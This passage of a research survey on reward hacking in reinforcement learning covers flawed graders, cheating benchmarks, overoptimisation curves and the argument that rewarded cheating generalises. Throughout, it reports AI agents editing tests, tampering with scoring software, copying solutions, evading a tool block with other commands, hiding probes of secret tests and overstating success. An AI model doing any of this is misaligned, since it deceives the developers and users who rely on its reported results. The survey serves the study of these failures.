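Yet the damage was small. The model trained with the stricter tests did only 0.20 points better on new problems, and a difference of more than 0.75 points is unlikely according to the analysis. Wrong programs received about the same share of rewards at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang concludes that training probably favoured mistakes the model was already making rather than teaching it to exploit the tests.

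The mistakes also had little in common. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different, so rewarding one would do little to encourage the others. This fits the earlier contrast between SimHack's single trick and EleutherAI's many exploits. But Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion weights and trained for 400 steps on short problems, so the result is weak evidence about large agents on long tasks. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false positives, unlike random ones, could make training collapse.

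The direction of a grader's errors also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks about access rules, where a program can determine exactly whether a decision and the reasons for it are right, and then made faulty versions of this grader. Across four of them, damage rose 2.3 times as steeply with errors that accepted bad work as with errors that rejected good work. This makes sense because the model can still learn from other good attempts when some are rejected, but accepted bad work gives it something wrong to copy.

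Developers may not notice this from the training records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows when the reward can rise while correctness falls, and that what developers observe during RLVR is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that a grader accepts. Suppose the pass rate rises from 7% to 20%. Correct answers that pass may have risen from 5% to 18%, while wrong answers that pass stayed at 2%. Or correct answers may have fallen from 5% to 4%, while wrong answers that pass rose from 2% to 16%. The rewards are the same in both cases, so developers can tell them apart only by checking the answers separately.

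### Shortcuts that leave no trace in the finished code

Better tests would reject more wrong programs but still accept a correct program that the model had copied. The Qwen Team therefore automatically reviewed each attempt's commands, file accesses and edits for suspicious behaviour.

*The Verification Horizon* separates two sources of trouble. Some shortcuts come from leaks built into the environment, such as a project history that contains the future fix, tests that the model can read, or scoring software that it can change. Others depend on what the model goes looking for, such as a published copy of the solution. Before the analysis, the team had already removed later changes from the project histories and disabled network access for tasks that did not need it. It then compared how often attempts with each behaviour passed:

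| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |
| *Leaks in the environment* | | |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Shaping the repair around the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Tampering with the scoring software | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Tampering with the tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
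| *Shortcuts the model seeks out* | | |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |

Attempts that exploited leaks in the environment generally passed less often than average, which the team interprets as a sign that its precautions had reduced the benefit of cheating. The clear exception was retrieving a ready-made solution, which occurred in only 4.32% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72.34% of the time, about 12 points above the average.

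These figures do not show how much each behaviour helped, because a model may use a shortcut mainly where it is already failing, or retrieve solutions mainly where they are easy to find. The overall correlation between retrieving a solution and passing was only 0.054, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

A behaviour with a below-average pass rate can still be rewarded. Multiplying each behaviour's frequency by its pass rate shows that about 26% of all passes came from attempts that fitted the code to visible tests, compared with about 5% from attempts that retrieved a solution. Some attempts in the first group may have been ordinary work, since programmers also read tests, but passing earned the same reward either way.

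Blocking one way to cheat does not stop a model from trying others. Rogero recounts that when the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, its agents tried to get around the block with different commands. The team later added a monitor that penalises suspicious attempts.

### AI judges that reward longer code

Some work has no obvious pass or fail standard. A web page can run without errors and still look terrible or have buttons that do nothing. The Qwen Team first tried using an AI model to judge web pages from their source code and screenshots. The model graded each page against a checklist, averaging 25.9 items per task, that included function, content and layout.

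Across 671 tasks, this judge's ranking of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, depending on which AI model did the judging. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of the individual match-ups between pages, though ties may explain part of that low figure. Ranking models well is therefore not enough reason to use a judge for rewards, because errors on single pages can cancel out in a ranking, while RL uses the score of each attempt.

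When the team used these judges in RL, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code for the appearance and behaviour of its pages. A judge that sees only source code and a still picture cannot check whether a menu opens or a form works, so it can give credit for code that appears to add a feature even if the feature is broken or useless.

The team replaced the old judges with a system that tries the page out. An AI model plans a series of clicks and other actions, software carries them out in a real browser, and a judge scores recordings of the results together with the code. RL with this system produced higher test scores, while the code stayed about the same length. The team tested only its own judges, so the result doesn't show that the new system is hard to fool in other ways. But it suggests that the old judges rewarded length because they had too little evidence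 of whether the pages worked.

Using a stronger AI model as the judge may not be enough. In a small additional experiment, Zhang asked two leading models to judge wrong programs of their own that had passed weak tests, and they were poor at recognising the errors. Zhang does not generalise from two models and one set of problems, but the result is a reason for caution when a model grades attempts by a copy of itself.

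### Why guessing pays

A grader can reward a bad action without making an error. Suppose it gives a model 1 point for a correct answer to a factual question and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever $p$ is above zero.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models continue to state falsehoods with confidence because most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. On such a test, even a blind guess at someone's birthday has a better expected score than not answering, since it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

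The researchers looked at ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader and can give partial credit, but judging by its instructions, admitting ignorance may score below a passable answer that contains false statements.

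Their argument is mainly about benchmarks, which influence what developers train models to do well. The same arithmetic applies when right-or-wrong grading determines the reward. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, guessing correctly twice, guessing wrongly four times and admitting ignorance twice. Under the GRPO formula, each correct guess gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other six attempts get −0.58. The six guesses average about +0.19, so training favours guessing over admitting ignorance, even though two thirds of the guesses were wrong.

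Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. Answering is then worthwhile only if:

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad p>t$$

With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point. In the same group of eight, admitting ignorance would now get an advantage of about +0.30, and the guesses would average about −0.10. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

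The proposal follows from the arithmetic, but the paper does not test whether training with such penalties makes models more honest. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining also causes some false statements, even when the training text contains no errors, especially about facts that appear in it only once.

For a coding agent, the penalty would solve only part of the problem. If the agent lost a point for a failed repair, reporting that the bug was too hard would score better than submitting a poor guess. But editing the test would still earn 1, and the honest report would still earn 0.

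### How often models cheat

Measured rates of cheating range from zero to more than half of attempts, largely because researchers count different things. Researchers usually test finished models, so they are measuring how models behave after training, not how often training rewarded cheating.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as analysing data and searching server records. It counts an exploit when a model's logged actions fall into one of six categories, including taking answers from files outside the task, altering the scoring software and skipping required steps. An attempt can count as an exploit even if its final answer is correct. In one case, a model worked out that the checker would not examine its work, then submitted invented results.

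The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model trained with RL alone. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's pretraining but then learned mainly from SFT, had a rate of 0.6%. This is good evidence that R1-Zero's training after pretraining made it more likely to cheat. It doesn't show that RL was the cause, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

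The benchmark's automatic rules can miss new kinds of cheating, so Thaman treats the rates as lower bounds. The smallest rates also need caution. Each type of task has ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would produce a rate of 1.7%, yet the paper lists some rates below 0.5%. The large differences between models are more reliable than the small ones. The newest models in the comparison are no longer current.

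*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking from test results rather than from the model's actions. Coding agents build 30 programs, from a small data reader to an operating system. The agents can run tests of individual features, but not the hidden tests that combine those features. The measure of reward hacking is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

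Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but the hidden tests showed large differences. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it only roughly predicts the gap.

Most of these failures were not deliberate. One agent built a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features did not work together. This is a false positive rather than reward hacking, as the first section defines those terms. Deliberate exploits were rare but could be extreme. One agent's "compiler" just stored the answers to the visible tests, so it passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones.

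The same run had already produced a genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software discarded it in favour of the fake one because the fake scored higher on the visible tests. The experiment involved no training, but the software selected by score, as RL does, and so favoured cheating in the same way.

Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap for the database program from 35 points to 9, but increased the gap for the compiler by 25 points. More tests seem to help when a model can do the work but lacks information about what matters, and to help less when the work is beyond its ability.

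In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests.

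The cheating made it almost impossible to measure the model's ability. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. How it treated the cheating changed the result enormously:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
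| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. In earlier METR tests from 2025, which Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 70% when told not to "reward hack", and 95% when told to use only the methods the designer probably intended. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

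### Do more capable models cheat more?

Rogero's survey includes two further studies that bear on this question. ImpossibleBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, gave models tasks that nobody could pass honestly, so every pass was a cheat. The software company Cursor looked for attempts that had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Together with the others, they give conflicting answers:

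| Study | What it counts as cheating | Do more capable models cheat more? |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, as described by NIST and Rogero | Passing a task that is impossible to pass honestly | Generally yes, except among Claude models |
| Cursor, as described by Rogero | Retrieving a known solution | Generally yes, except among GPT models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Passing visible tests more often than hidden ones | No, stronger models have smaller gaps |
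| Thaman | Taking a logged action in one of six categories | No simple pattern |
| METR | Exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies | Not tested directly, though GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies define cheating. SpecBench counts ordinary programming failures, and stronger models make fewer of those. ImpossibleBench removes the honest solution, so greater ability can only help a model cheat. For the same models, the cheating rate could therefore fall with ability on SpecBench and rise on ImpossibleBench, and both results could be accurate.

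Training also affects how often models cheat. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed nearly the same share of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%, a difference that ability alone cannot explain.

The difficulty of the tasks may reconcile much of the rest. Consider a model that cheats only when it can't find an honest solution, can find an exploit, and is willing to use it. Suppose it is willing half the time. The rate of cheating is then the product of three numbers:

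| Model and task | No honest solution | Can find an exploit | Willing to use it | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Better model, same tasks | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| Strong model, same tasks | 5% | 90% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Strong model, harder tasks | 50% | 90% | 50% | 22.5% |

On a fixed set of tasks, a model cheats more as its ability grows, then less as it becomes strong enough that it rarely needs to cheat. When it moves on to harder tasks, it cheats again, at a higher rate than before. This is only a rough guide, because real models also cheat when they could have succeeded honestly.

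Thaman's results support the link between difficulty and cheating. All 13 models cheated more often on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same opportunities to cheat but took a median of 23 actions to complete honestly instead of 12. The cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although an increase that small in a single model could be due to chance. A low cheating rate on tasks that a model finds easy is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave on the harder tasks that developers train it on next.

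## What stronger optimisation does to an imperfect reward

A grader that makes few mistakes at first can still be a poor training target, because training moves the model towards whatever scores highest, including outputs the grader overrates. The damage depends on how far training goes and what other ways the model could earn the reward.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a demanding standard. Write $J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{r^\star}(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with:

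$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi)<J_{\tilde r}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{r^\star}(\pi)>J_{r^\star}(\pi')$$

In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each reward gives the robot some number of points for each room:

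| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone outscores the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | One room never outscores two |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, which is worth more |

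The second and third proxies are safe only if the robot makes a fixed choice about each room. The second, for example, ignores the kitchen. A robot that cleans only the attic every day averages 1 point on both rewards. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher once the robot can act at random.

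Language models also sample their outputs at random, so the general result matters for them. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same average score.

The argument is simplest for policies that can make a random choice at the start of a task and stick to it. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Take a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both, and mix them by picking one at random for each task. Any other policy has the same proxy reward as some mixture, say the one that picks the best policy 60% of the time. If its true reward instead matched that of the 40% mixture, the 50% mixture would have a lower proxy reward than this policy but a higher true reward, so the pair would be hackable. The two percentages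 must therefore agree for every policy, which means the rewards rank all policies identically. A harder proof covers policies that choose afresh in each situation. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy are considered, but any finite list of policies that differ in behaviour does allow non-trivial unhackable pairs.

The theorem does not show that the harm must be large or that training will find the harmful change. A pair counts as hackable even if the true reward can fall by only a millionth of a point. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true one, such as a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which optimising the proxy is unlikely to produce. Skalse and colleagues accept these limits and call their definition arguably too strict, but they still conclude that learned rewards "cannot be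 safely optimized", which goes further than the theorem. A developer needs to know how much the true reward can fall and how likely training is to cause that fall.

### What the KL penalty lets through

The formula that showed how RL can enlarge a slight preference for confident answers also shows what the KL penalty does to a cheat. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, the best possible policy under the penalised objective is:

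$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each output's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To see why this policy is optimal, substitute it into the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

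The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose the old model edits the calendar test in 0.1% of its attempts, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The multiplier for a pass is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If no honest attempt succeeds, the total weight is $0.001\times 22{,}026\approx 22.0$ for attempts that edit the test and 0.999 for failures, so the optimal policy edits the test about 96% of the time.

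If 5% of the old model's attempts are honest successes, these have a weight of about 1,101, and the edit's share is only 2%. The multiplier is the same for every pass, so honest successes still outnumber edits fifty to one, as they did before training. (Updates without the penalty can widen that ratio, as the three-option policy showed earlier.)

| $\beta$ | Cheats, if no honest attempt succeeds | Cheats, if 5% succeed at first | Honest successes, if 5% succeed at first |
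|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 1.7% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 2.0% | 98.0% |

A penalty strong enough to keep cheating rare on the impossible task also prevents most of the learning on the feasible one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is too small to deter cheating. A policy that always edits the test incurs a penalty of $0.1\times\log 1000\approx 0.69$ but earns a reward of 1, so it still scores higher than staying at the starting policy.

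Honest repairs also do less to keep the edit rare if they earn less reward. If an honest repair scored only 0.5, perhaps because it passed half the tests, the edit would make up about 72% of attempts, even though honest repairs started out fifty times as common. Real training may stop before it reaches any of these optimal policies, so the table shows what training moves towards and does not forecast where it will stop.

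Korbak and colleagues describe the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the old model is the starting belief and the reward is new evidence. On this view, a grader that passes an edited test supplies false evidence, and a better training algorithm would only follow that evidence more accurately.

### A reward model in place of people

Developers can inspect the files to see whether a model has edited a test. But when the goal is to please people, measuring the true reward throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of people. This "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion weights and came from the InstructGPT project, compared pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.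 They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and used the gold model only to measure the results.

They optimised in two ways. One was RL, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and software keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers call this *overoptimisation*. They measured the distance from the starting model as $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ and found that these curves fitted the gold score:

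$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the improvement in the gold score, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $b$ sets how fast the improvement wears off. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to the starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance.

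Suppose $a=1$ and $b=0.25$. The KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so quality would peak when software picks from about 150 answers. Picking from 24 million would give answers no better, on average, than the model's first answer. These constants are invented, but the shape of the curve is based on evidence. The researchers chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also fit results for up to 60,000.

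They also show what happened with one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a reward model with 12 million weights:

| Answers to pick from | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
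| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results on single questions are noisier than the averages that the curves plot. The riddle also shows that the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, since the model scores the pothole above the sponge.

### Why quality rises and then falls

Random noise in the proxy explains part of the pattern. Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The average true quality of answers with proxy score $s$ is then:

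$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise in the score varies as much as quality does, answers that score 4 have an average quality of 2. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but with noise of this kind, average quality still rises with the score.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Selecting for length helps at first, because many of the model's answers are too short, but later produces answers that are far too long.

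Larger reward models resisted this better. In RL, $a$ barely changed with the reward model's size but $b$ shrank, so a bigger reward model mostly delayed and softened the decline. More data generally helped too, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but going through the same comparisons four times did not. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

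The experiment is dated, since it used models from the GPT-3 family. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the models they tested could not do. Because the gold model's scores counted as correct by definition, the experiment doesn't cover cases where the labels themselves are wrong.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

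Later studies have found the same rise and fall in several settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which used the same kind of gold model, describes it as the usual result of optimising a fixed reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train no separate reward model, so developers can't avoid overoptimisation just by leaving that model out. The 2024 paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The RL curve fitted its results well, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

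The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The safe divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. To double the divergence, developers have to square that number, for example from 600 to 360,000, and the best achievable improvement then grows by only about 40%.

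Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights, smaller reward models of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. The tests involved selecting or reweighting answers that the language model had already written, with no RL training or human labels.

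The true reward may not rise even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning with a proxy reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7. The true reward stayed near zero throughout, so there was no early improvement that the developers could have kept by stopping sooner.

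Wang and colleagues think the curves support the view that reward hacking is a structural instability of training on a proxy. The evidence is strong for cases where the proxy stays fixed while the policy moves away from the data used to build the proxy. It is weaker for training in which developers limit that movement or keep correcting the proxy.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build the starting model into the definition of reward hacking. They first require the proxy to be reasonable, meaning that it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward across what a base policy does:

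$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde r-J_{\tilde r}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\tilde r}}\cdot\frac{r^\star-J_{r^\star}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{r^\star}}\right]>0$$

Here $\sigma_{\tilde r}$ and $\sigma_{r^\star}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than Skalse's.

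One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys, because journeys usually get shorter as average speed rises when people drive normally. But when the self-driving cars were trained to maximise average speed, they learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the drivers stuck behind the blocking cars could not join it.

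By this definition, whether the calendar program's test is a good proxy depends on the model, as the two cases calculated above show. If 5% of attempts succeed honestly and 0.1% cheat, passing the test has a correlation of about 0.99 with a correct repair, so the test is an excellent proxy. If a weaker model passes only by cheating, and the developers consider an edited test worse than an honest failure, the correlation is negative and the test is not a proxy at all.

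Some rewarded bad actions also fall outside the definition. In the first case, training raises honest successes from 5% to 98%, so it doesn't count as reward hacking, even though cheating becomes twenty times as common.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower limit on the true improvement:

$$\frac{J_{r^\star}(\pi)-J_{r^\star}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{r^\star}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde r}(\pi)-J_{\tilde r}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\tilde r}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})}\right)$$

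The *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi$ is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}}-1$ over the situations the new policy reaches and the actions it takes. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.9 and the proxy has improved by 2 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 9, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.77 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 25, the lower bound is negative, so the true reward may not have improved at all.

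The formula suggests replacing the KL penalty with one proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which penalises actions that used to be rare much more heavily. When the test edit goes from 0.1% to 96% of attempts, the KL divergence is about 6.4 and $\chi^2$ is about 914. The new penalty also covers the situations a policy brings about, not only its choices in each one. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's choices, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

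These are the true rewards in two of their experiments, where higher is better:

| Training | Diabetes care (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | Same as the row above |
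| True reward | −43.4 | – |

For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the last two penalties are identical, and the gain over KL (0.13) is smaller than the variation between KL runs (0.27). The evidence for the new penalty is much stronger in the simulations with many steps, which are more like the work of coding agents. But the researchers did not test the penalty on coding agents, which would need a second network to estimate the divergence. The table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers found using the true reward. Developers could not do that, although the new penalty worked across a wider range of strengths.

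### Stopping before the peak

A developer might reply that a reward doesn't have to be right everywhere. Developers can stop training while quality is still rising, then use new labels to correct the reward before they continue.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping in their experiments. It made training settle at a shorter distance from the starting model but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

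The proxy keeps rising after true quality has peaked, so developers need another measure of quality to know when to stop optimising. Without one, they have to stop early enough to be safe under pessimistic assumptions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule of this kind in small simulated environments. The rule prevented a decline in true reward in every case, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the environment.

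Even a perfect measure of average quality would miss some cheating. When 5% of attempts at the calendar program succeed honestly, average quality improves all the way to the optimum even as cheats rise from 0.1% to 2%, so a rule based on the average would never stop the run. When no honest attempt succeeds, any increase in reward comes from more cheating, so it is best not to start training. Early stopping works better for rewards that go wrong gradually, such as a preference for longer answers, than for rewards with a single exploitable flaw.

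### Which outputs to relabel

Fresh labels had already helped GPT-2 write better summaries in 2019. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, then raises the final gold score by:

$$b\,d\log k$$

Going from two rounds to four helps as much as going from one to two, so each further round helps less. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated the process with a gold model and found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimisation never disappeared.

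Which outputs people label also matters. In a sample of 256 attempts from the old model, a cheat with a probability of 0.1% per attempt has only a 23% chance of appearing at least once. After training has made the cheat the usual answer, almost any sample would contain it.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with trivia questions for which the user suggests a wrong answer. The starting model agreed with the user 3.1% of the time. The optimal policy for an AI judge that rewarded agreement, calculated using the formula above with a $\beta$ of 0.25, raised this error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the starting model's answers left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers.

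Their alternative, *envelope sampling*, takes outputs from the model that would result from training on the flawed judge and gives extra weight to the less likely ones. With the same number of labels, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

A second experiment actually trained a model to write notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The AI judge gave credit for recording vital signs, so it overrated notes that contained invented ones. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using only eight labelled notes. When those notes came from the starting model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training, but when they came from envelope sampling, it fell to 1.0%. Another AI model labelled the notes in place of physicians, so the experiment shows that it helps to label the right notes but doesn't test how well doctors would spot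 the inventions.

These results support collecting fresh labels, provided that developers label the kinds of output training is moving the model towards and that labellers can recognise the fault. An edited test is obvious to anyone who opens the file. Fresh labels would help less with the persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, because evaluators often approved them.

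## What models learn from being rewarded for bad actions

When training rewards a coding agent for editing the test in the calendar program, the agent edits the test more often on that task. It may have learned only how to pass that kind of test, or it may have learned something that also changes how it behaves on work with no tests. Some researchers treat rewarded bad actions as a safety problem because of the second possibility.

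### The risk argument

Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, then both at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in 2022. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable model on many kinds of task by having people rate its work. The raters sometimes make mistakes, so a model scores higher by doing whatever they will rate highly than by always being honest. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky says such a company should aim for "accurate reinforcement", which means rewarding behaviour that is good rather than behaviour that only looks good.

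The argument has three premises:

1. Training rewards some bad actions.
2. The model learns something more general from those rewards than the particular trick.
3. The model applies this general lesson in situations where nobody is grading it.

If all three are true, a flaw in one training task can affect how the model behaves everywhere. The edited tests, copied sentences and flattering answers in earlier sections are ample evidence for the first premise. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) connects the first premise to the second. If rewards are wrong on even a fraction of tasks, a model could learn to cheat on those and then on new ones. Such rewards would also encourage the model to think about where its developers' oversight is weak.

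Some evidence suggests that agents behave similarly outside training. Rogero cites the research group Transluce's analysis of real coding sessions, in which agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce classed nearly 2% of the cases as severe. The sessions don't show where the agents learned to do this, so they support the third premise only if the second is also true.

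### Three lessons from one reward

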